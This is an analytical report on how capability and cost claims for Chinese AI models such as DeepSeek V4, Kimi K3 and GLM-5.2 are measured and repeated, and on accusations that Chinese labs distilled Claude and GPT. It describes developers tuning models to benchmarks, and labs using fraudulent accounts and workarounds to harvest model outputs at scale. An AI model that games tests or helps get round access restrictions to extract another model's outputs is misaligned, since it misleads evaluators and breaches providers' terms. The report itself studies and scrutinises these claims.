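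## How developers, evaluators and officials report capability and cost

In the spring of 2026, published estimates put DeepSeek V4 two months, three to six months or eight months behind the best American models. All of these estimates came from two sets of test results, one published by DeepSeek and the other by CAISI. Developers choose what to measure and under what conditions, and officials and journalists often repeat the results without the conditions. Cost figures are also repeated without their conditions, and many people took DeepSeek's figure for a single training run to be the full cost of a frontier model.

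### DeepSeek's results and CAISI's

In its V4 paper, DeepSeek compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese rivals on 22 tests. V4 came first on two sets of programming puzzles and one set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek also published unfavourable results, such as a score of 58% on a test of factual knowledge where Gemini scored 76%. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's figures alone would have put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instead of with the much older GPT-5.

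DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months fell between the two. It was based on standard reasoning tests, where DeepSeek wrote that V4 had passed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited the estimate as a concession about the model in general, not just its reasoning. It also understated DeepSeek's claim by describing V4 as "comparable to" GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. DeepSeek had used that description for V4-Flash, its smaller model, and had called the large one superior to both.

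Much of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments of V4 comes from their choice of tests. V4 did worst on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CAISI's hacking puzzles, and DeepSeek reported none of them. DeepSeek could not have reported PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, so that omission is not a sign that DeepSeek hid a bad result.

But DeepSeek and CAISI also disagreed on a test they both used. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's table lists 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. DeepSeek ran V4 in its own agent program and allowed it up to 500 steps, whereas CAISI used the same simple setup for every model. V4 scored about seven points lower in CAISI's test, and Opus about two points lower. CAISI's score for V4 has a margin of error of nearly three points, so chance may account for part of the difference, but V4 probably does better in DeepSeek's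 own setup.

Developers also choose how much working a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and customers pay for that working. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 32% with the working turned off, 94% on its "high" setting and 95% on "max". On a harder set, the scores were 0.4%, 27% and 38%. The setting made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified, where scores ranged from 74% to 81%. DeepSeek tested the American models at high settings too, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a customer who chooses a cheaper setting will not get the advertised performance on hard problems.

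Prompts also affect scores. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave V4 a longer prompt that asked for a rigorous proof. Zhipu used a "tailored instruction prompt" on one programming test, according to *GLM 5.2 FP8*, its model notes on Hugging Face. CAISI found that Zhipu's wording for mathematics questions raised scores by 5% to 10%.

Some of DeepSeek's evidence comes from tests that nobody else can run. To measure coding on real work, it collected about 200 tasks from its engineers and kept 30. V4 solved 67% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%, which DeepSeek described as approaching the level of Opus. The gap is one task, and the standard error on V4's score is about nine percentage points, so the test cannot show which model is better. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes and 39% leaned towards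 yes. They were judging their employer's product, although they did complain that it made trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

### Zhipu's comparison with Claude Opus

Zhipu wrote that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. For example, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company's summary on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists scores of 81 for GLM-5.2 and 85 for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work. CAISI quoted Zhipu's claim beside its own result on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Opus 4.6, which is older than both Claude models in Zhipu's comparison, scored 60%.

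The natural suspicion is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A developer can include them deliberately, but it also happens by accident, because public tests circulate on websites that developers collect text from. Contamination is unlikely to have helped much on PortBench, because CAISI has never published it.

The table sets PortBench beside SWE-bench Verified, which is public. CAISI ran both tests on all six models.

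| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points even on the public test, so contamination cannot fully explain why CAISI rated the model lower than Zhipu did. Zhipu's choice of tests and settings must account for some of the difference.

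### Whether American labs do the same

The table also gives some reason to doubt American scores. Opus 4.8 scored 26 points lower on the held-out PortBench than on the public SWE-bench Verified. That drop is closer to those of the two Chinese models (30 and 34 points) than to GPT-5.5's (three points). The tests measure different skills, so a drop does not prove contamination. But from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose eight points on the public test and barely changed on the held-out one.

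Two better-known cases are American. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high position on Arena, the voting site, for its open model Llama 4 Maverick, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned it. The downloadable version ranked far lower. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a test OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it four months later. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power.

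CAISI compares Chinese developers' claims with its own results but doesn't do the same for Anthropic or OpenAI, so readers of its evaluations see only Chinese companies corrected. DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish detailed notes on how they ran their capability tests. A former State Department official was therefore too harsh on capability when writing in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that American developers test rigorously and document their work extensively while "Chinese developers do neither". The criticism is fairer on safety, since Zhipu published no results of its own for hacking skill, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

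### Moonshot's caveats about K3

Developers sometimes claim less than they could. Moonshot said near the top of its launch post for Kimi K3 that the model's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It added at the end that users would notice a gap in experience between K3 and those two models.

Moonshot's own table supports this. K3 had the highest score on seven of 35 tests, while Fable 5 beat it on 22. The seven included tests of long programming tasks, web research and spreadsheets, and quoting only those seven could make K3 look like the world's best model. Some of its leads were small. On BrowseComp, a web research test, K3 scored 91.2 with a technique for compressing old text and 90.4 without it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

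Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, often in its own coding program, and took many of its rivals' scores from other sources. Three of the 35 tests were Moonshot's own. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Moonshot also reported K3's score in a standard program, which differed by only 0.2 points from the score in its own. This suggests that Moonshot's program gave K3 little unfair advantage on that test, but it isn't evidence about the others.

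Developers try a new model within hours, so they would quickly have found out if K3 was worse than Fable 5. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed two models, which made it easier to believe that K3 had beaten the rest, including Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

### What DeepSeek's training costs include

The best-known cost figure in Chinese AI, $5.576 million, comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU hours used for training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The main training run took 2.664 million hours, extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

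Outsiders can check whether the hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in a training run at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Dividing the training run's total calculations by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at the usual numerical precision. Well-run training often reaches that level, so there is little reason to doubt the figure for the run itself.

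DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used its own chips and valued their time at a rental price. When R1 became famous in January 2025, commentators attributed the $5.6 million to R1 and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. A fairer comparison was with one American training run. Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. That would make V3 several times cheaper, a real achievement, but not hundreds of times cheaper.

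The confusion returned in September 2025, when DeepSeek's paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. Its supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU hours at the same $2 an hour. This covered only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Including the cost of training the base model brings the total to nearly $5.9 million, or 20 times as much. Several news reports nevertheless gave $294,000 as the cost of R1.

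Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them would cost another $944 million. The estimate relied on a count of about 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that count.

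| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | The training that turned V3's base model into R1 | The base model, earlier experiments, staff |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training, at an assumed rental price | Earlier experiments, staff, data, buying chips |
| 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million) | DeepSeek's spending on servers and chips in 2025 | Staff, chips bought in earlier years |
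| $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis' estimate of the cost of DeepSeek's servers up to January 2025 | Running costs, staff |

All four figures could be right, because they measure different things. The first two show how efficiently DeepSeek trains a model whose design it has already worked out. A rival that wanted to build a similar lab would need to know the last two. American companies also spend much more on research than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models.

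The same accounting would also make V4 look cheap. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its main training run took about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's cost per unit of computation, the run would have cost about $16 million. That estimate is about 1% of the 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) DeepSeek spent on servers and chips in the first seven months of 2026, though much of that spending paid for serving customers and building capacity.

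### The cost of using the models

CAISI has come to opposite conclusions about what DeepSeek's models cost to use, as distinct from what they cost to train. In a September 2025 press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this claim on only one U.S. model, which on average cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 tests.

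In May 2026 CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. V4's cost per task ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

The result varied because the two companies charge differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. Its output was cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50, and it charged a fifth of OpenAI's price for input it had recently processed. Agents benefit most from that last price because they reread the same files many times. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude money spent on failed attempts.

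By July, DeepSeek was charging $0.87 for output, a quarter of the price CAISI had used. If its other prices had fallen by as much, V4 would have been cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven tests. In August DeepSeek raised the price, and at busy hours it was slightly higher than in CAISI's comparison. A claim that a Chinese model is cheap can therefore go out of date within weeks, even without a new model.

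Token prices can also mislead when one model uses more tokens than another for the same task. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) put K3's token price at roughly half that of GPT-5.6 Sol and a third that of Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that a typical task cost about $0.94 with K3, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 must have used about twice as many tokens. Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task, about three times as much as K3, which matches the difference in their token prices.

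Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Semafor estimated in *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) that the Nvidia chips needed for the most capable version of K3 would cost several million dollars. Semafor therefore thought K3 was good news for Nvidia's shareholders, although the company's share price had fallen.

### The two weeks after K3's launch

K3 led Arena's ranking for web pages within 24 hours of its launch on 16 July 2026, according to the technology news site TNW. Sacks gave his warning about regulation the next day, and Axios wrote that America's lead was "gone". At that point, most of the independent evidence was a day of votes on web design, Arena's text ranking and K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index.

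Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, after comparing K3's results with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind. Most of the apparent collapse came from comparing the two models on different tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 trailed by about two months in April and K3 by a little over one in July, so the gap shrank by less than a month.

Fedasiuk hedged the claim that the gap was a "matter of weeks", but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce repeated it without the hedge and with a more specific figure in its headline, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. In *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, Liu (2026) more cautiously described a gap of weeks as something people in Silicon Valley feared.

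On 18 July, Fortune ran an Associated Press story, O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (2026), whose headline also called K3 "just as good and half the price". This was fair for Claude Opus 4.8, which K3 beat on most of Moonshot's tests at about half the cost per task, but wrong for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Moonshot had admitted. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quoted the admission, along with an analyst who thought OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3. The article also reported complaints of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on tests instead of on real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice and guessed it was six months behind.

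On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. They called the work preliminary. They had run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single test with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than other models' scores.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that the report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and he credited America's innovators. K3 did trail those models overall, but the report covered only hacking tests, so it could not show that. Lutnick also left out that K3 had beaten every earlier open-weight model and had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder gave the correct scope in its headline for the same results, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber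 exploits*.

Earlier, in the September 2025 press release, Lutnick said CAISI's evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI had found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, with smaller differences elsewhere.

By the end of July, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours chip controls, had said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the joint assessment concluded K3 was probably about six months behind in hacking. The published assessment doesn't include that figure, though a reader could estimate one from its chart of past models. McGuire also said Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Fable, but Moonshot had said K3 trailed them.

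### How Chinese state media reported K3

China Daily covered K3 on 20 July, before the hacking results came out. It was more restrained than some American outlets, reporting that K3 ranked third in the world behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It quoted an American, Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, who thought Chinese open models might now be two or three months behind instead of six to nine. Stoica also co-founded Arena, whose ranking K3 had just topped. China Daily left out Moonshot's remark about user experience.

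The article was mostly about business. It described K3's price, which was high by Chinese standards, as a sign that the industry was maturing, and reported that Moonshot was asking its shareholders to approve a listing in Hong Kong. An expert told the paper that a successful listing would encourage other Chinese developers to follow. A small gap helps Moonshot's case to investors, and so does being third, because they can still expect the company to rise.

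On 30 July, the Beijing Municipal Government described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as one of the world's top open-source models. This is consistent with CAISI's earlier assessment that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But comparing it only with open models is more flattering, because that leaves out the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which are open.

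### What the speakers gain

Sacks can cite a small gap between American and Chinese AI to argue against regulation, Moonshot can cite it to attract investors and customers, and critics of American spending can cite it to question what the money has bought. If the gap is large, Lutnick can claim success for the administration and supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls work. American labs can use either claim, because they want investors to believe that they are well ahead and Washington to believe that China is close behind.

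Sacks and Lutnick, who both work with Trump, gave opposite accounts of K3 within a week but reached compatible conclusions. Sacks told Axios that the United States would win if it stuck with Trump's approach, and Lutnick presented the US lead as proof that America was already winning. Because either account could be used to support the policy, neither is strong evidence of the size of the gap.

CAISI is under political pressure. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about the loss of two CAISI directors since April and about press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some model assessments. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship. The documents support this complaint, since the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered censorship and the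 GLM-5.2 assessment did not. Khanna is an opponent of the administration, and his letter is inconsistent about how the second director, Chris Fall, left. It first says that Fall resigned and later that the White House "abruptly ousted" him.

Officials can also shape opinion by withholding results. The former State Department official who wrote in Just Security recalled that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but that the results stayed inside the government. CAISI first published an evaluation of R1 eight months later.

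There is little sign so far that political pressure has distorted the results CAISI publishes. It reported that V4 was cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than V4 had been. Neither finding fits Lutnick's message. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, shared responsibility for the K3 tests. CAISI's numbers are more trustworthy than politicians' statements about them, but outsiders can't tell what it has left unpublished.

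### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader can test most claims about Chinese models with a few questions:

1. **Who ran the test, and who chose it?** DeepSeek and CAISI got different results for V4 even on a test they both used.
2. **What did the test cover?** K3 led at building web pages and was far behind at hacking, a week apart.
3. **Which models were in the comparison, and how old were they?** "Best open-source model" excludes most of the American leaders.
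4. **Could the developer have trained on the questions?** A held-out test is better evidence, whichever country the model comes from.
5. **What effort setting, tools and prompts did each model get?** A score at maximum effort may cost more than the customer is willing to pay.
6. **What does a cost figure count, and on what date?** It may be the price of a token, the cost of a finished task, one training run or everything the company spends.
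7. **Would the speaker have recommended the same policy if the result had gone the other way?** If so, look at the result itself and ignore the speaker's conclusion.

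## Distillation: how much the labs learned from American models

American officials and AI companies accuse all three labs of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The evidence that the labs collected answers from Claude is fairly detailed, but it comes mostly from Anthropic. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much those answers improved the Chinese models.

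### How distillation works

Fudan University traces the technique to 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described a small "student" model that learns from a large "teacher". In the original method, the student copies the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. Suppose a teacher completing a sentence gives "big" a 70% chance, "large" 25% and all other words 5%. Training moves the student's probabilities, q, towards the teacher's, p, by minimising

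−Σ p log q

summed over all the words. Customers of a closed model usually see only the word it picked, here "big". The student can then only minimise −log q for that one word, which is the same as ordinary training on text. Each example carries less information, so the student needs more of them. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this version.

A developer that wants to learn from a closed model goes through four steps:

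1. It writes questions or tasks in the areas where the student is weak, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out the bad examples. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and another model can grade an essay.
4. It trains the student on the rest until the student tends to produce similar answers by itself.

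Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed this procedure in a November 2024 paper. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported this example in an investigation that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

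The stronger "teacher" model can also help without supplying answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing well. The teacher can write thousands of new tasks or grade the student's attempts. A student trained this way can sometimes beat its teacher, because it learns from its own successful attempts.

### What a student can learn

DeepSeek found that training a small model on examples from a stronger one improved its reasoning much more than reinforcement learning alone. Its January 2025 paper on R1 described training six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples.

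Distillation is best at passing on habits that are visible in a model's output, such as the style of its answers, how it breaks a problem into parts and checks its work, and when it searches the web or runs a program. The student model must already have enough knowledge to use these habits. Most of that knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses far more text than anyone is accused of collecting from Claude. Anthropic's largest figure for Moonshot is 23 million exchanges. If the replies averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.14% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro.

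A small share of the data can still matter a lot. Distilled answers are most valuable in post-training, which took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours.

A developer cannot get a chip cluster, or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, from a teacher model's answers. The Fudan article correctly argues that model design is similar, since an answer from Claude does not reveal how to build DeepSeek's memory-saving attention mechanism. But the article plays down how much post-training contributes to the scores that made the Chinese labs famous. DeepSeek's R1 paper notes another limit of distillation, which is that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

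### The accusations up to June 2026

OpenAI made the first major accusation in January 2025, days after R1 came out, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. It did not publish the evidence. Users had noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which could be a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up the habit from the many ChatGPT conversations on public web pages. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the full reasoning.

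In a February 2026 letter to the House of Representatives' China committee, OpenAI described signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. OpenAI's cautious reference to attempts leaves open how much any DeepSeek model gained.

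In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all through fraudulent accounts. The company said Moonshot had concentrated on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and write out reasoning. It had also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

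Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the charge more credible than a bare assertion. But Anthropic published no logs and only an approximation of a typical prompt, so outsiders have to trust its account of who sent the requests and why.

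DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total. It had 150,000 exchanges, about a fifth as many as the examples it had used to distil R1. That could help with a narrow job such as grading, but it is too little to explain a frontier model's general ability. Anthropic could see only its own traffic and what its partners shared, so DeepSeek might have taken more from other companies.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. He named no company and published no supporting data. He promised that the government would share information with American labs, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies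 accountable. Lawfare, a site on national security law, called this "a little governmental fist-shaking".

Kratsios conceded that distilled models cannot do everything the originals can, but he argued that they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a model and keeps the replies, without getting the model's weights. Some coverage confused this with hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), for example, described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks.

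In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had set up to work on safety. In June, Anthropic wrote to senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

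### From the K3 charge to the September reports

On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, Kratsios made a much more specific accusation. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote on X, adding that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. He also alleged that the company had used banned Nvidia chips. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* quotes the post, which contains no dates, number of exchanges or technical evidence. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

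Three American security agencies followed on 8 September with an advisory against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the agencies' allegations that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

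The agencies objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had never claimed that the figure included data, and buying answers would have added little to it. At the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would have cost $30,000. If DeepSeek did distil, the figure leaves out a larger cost, that of the research that made the American models worth copying.

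Two days later Anthropic published new figures, which EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Daily average in the September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
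| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million from May to July | 1.6 million |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) describes a practice that could be one reason for the increase. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. This would give a company with a popular free chatbot a steady supply of realistic questions. If the allegation is true, the companies also passed Chinese users' conversations to a foreign company.

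DeepSeek's July exchanges came too late to help the V4 preview in April, but they could have helped the general release of V4-Pro in August or V4.1-Flash in September. If Zhipu's 17 days were consecutive, they started no earlier than 15 June, the day before GLM-5.2 came out, so they could have helped GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2.

### The Chinese replies and the law

The labs have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Moonshot did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment on K3. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in documents accompanying R1's publication in *Nature*. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's base model had trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The denial covers only R1, and a reviewer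 could not easily check it without the training data.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July. It said the American charges had no evidence or legal basis, pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the release of American and Chinese models, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese ones. The short interval limits how much a Chinese lab could have learned from any one American model, but a lab copying its rivals would also release its models soon after theirs. CSET, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry rejected the charge while defending distillation as widespread.

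After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

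Chinese academics and industry figures accuse the American companies of double standards. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The Fudan article notes that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on outputs of OpenAI's models. It also cites Anthropic's proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

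The article's other example, the coding tool Cursor, is a weaker comparison because Moonshot had published the weights that Cursor used. Moonshot is accused of breaching Anthropic's terms by taking answers from a service that Anthropic does not sell in China. Still, the precedents show that people in the field considered distillation normal before it became a dispute between countries.

Distillation itself is legal, but OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Breaking a contract is different from stealing intellectual property, and no court has clearly decided whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's rights. Copyright may offer little help, because the US Copyright Office does not register machine-written text without human authorship. American companies would probably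 have a better case over the fraudulent accounts than over the training. US officials in Chengdu warned only that some of the activity "could" amount to theft.

### Whether K3 came from Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had at most six and a half weeks to collect Fable's answers, filter them, train on them and test the result on the 35 benchmarks in its launch post.

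Moonshot could hardly have trained K3 from scratch in that time, so Fable cannot have shaped most of what K3 knows. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 104 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to learn from 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H800 chips would take about 70 days. A larger cluster of newer chips would be faster, but Moonshot would still have needed to settle K3's design and prepare its data long before Fable came out.

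Post-training, by contrast, can take only days once the base model is finished. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows how quickly a prepared team can start distilling from a different model. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in June and early July to improve K3's programming and agent work, the areas where K3 did best.

Anthropic wrote in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that one case of illicit distillation involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This offers some support for what Kratsios had said, although the sentence does not identify the lab. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges for Moonshot from May to July covers several models and continues past K3's launch, so the number that came from Fable in time for K3 must be smaller.

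If Anthropic's records are right, older Claude models probably contributed more to K3 than Fable did, because Moonshot had made 3.4 million exchanges with them by February and had months to use them. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude while developing K3 than the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable. K3's test results do not settle the matter, because K3 could have trailed Fable on most tests with or without distillation.

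The government could strengthen its case without revealing everything it knows by publishing the dates of the exchanges and the number that came from Fable, or by letting independent experts inspect the logs in confidence. Moonshot could respond by showing how K3 performed before and after the period when the company allegedly used Fable's outputs, though a large jump would count against the company.

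### The inference from K3's hacking scores

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak results in the July hacking tests were a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers collected from Claude would include plenty of programming but little hacking. A model trained on those answers could match Western models on ordinary tests but do worse at writing exploits, as K3 did.

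The explanation is coherent, but K3's scores are not good evidence for it because they would not be very surprising even if it were wrong. Chinese models had trailed at hacking for more than a year, and The Decoder itself noted that K3 fitted the existing gap of four to seven months. Moonshot may also have put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 further weakens the inference. The security agencies say Zhipu also distilled Claude and GPT. If training on filtered answers leaves a model especially weak at hacking, GLM-5.2 should have done worse at hacking than at other subjects. CAISI instead found it four months behind American models at hacking and six months behind overall. However, the agencies have not said how much Claude and GPT output Zhipu had collected before GLM-5.2's release.

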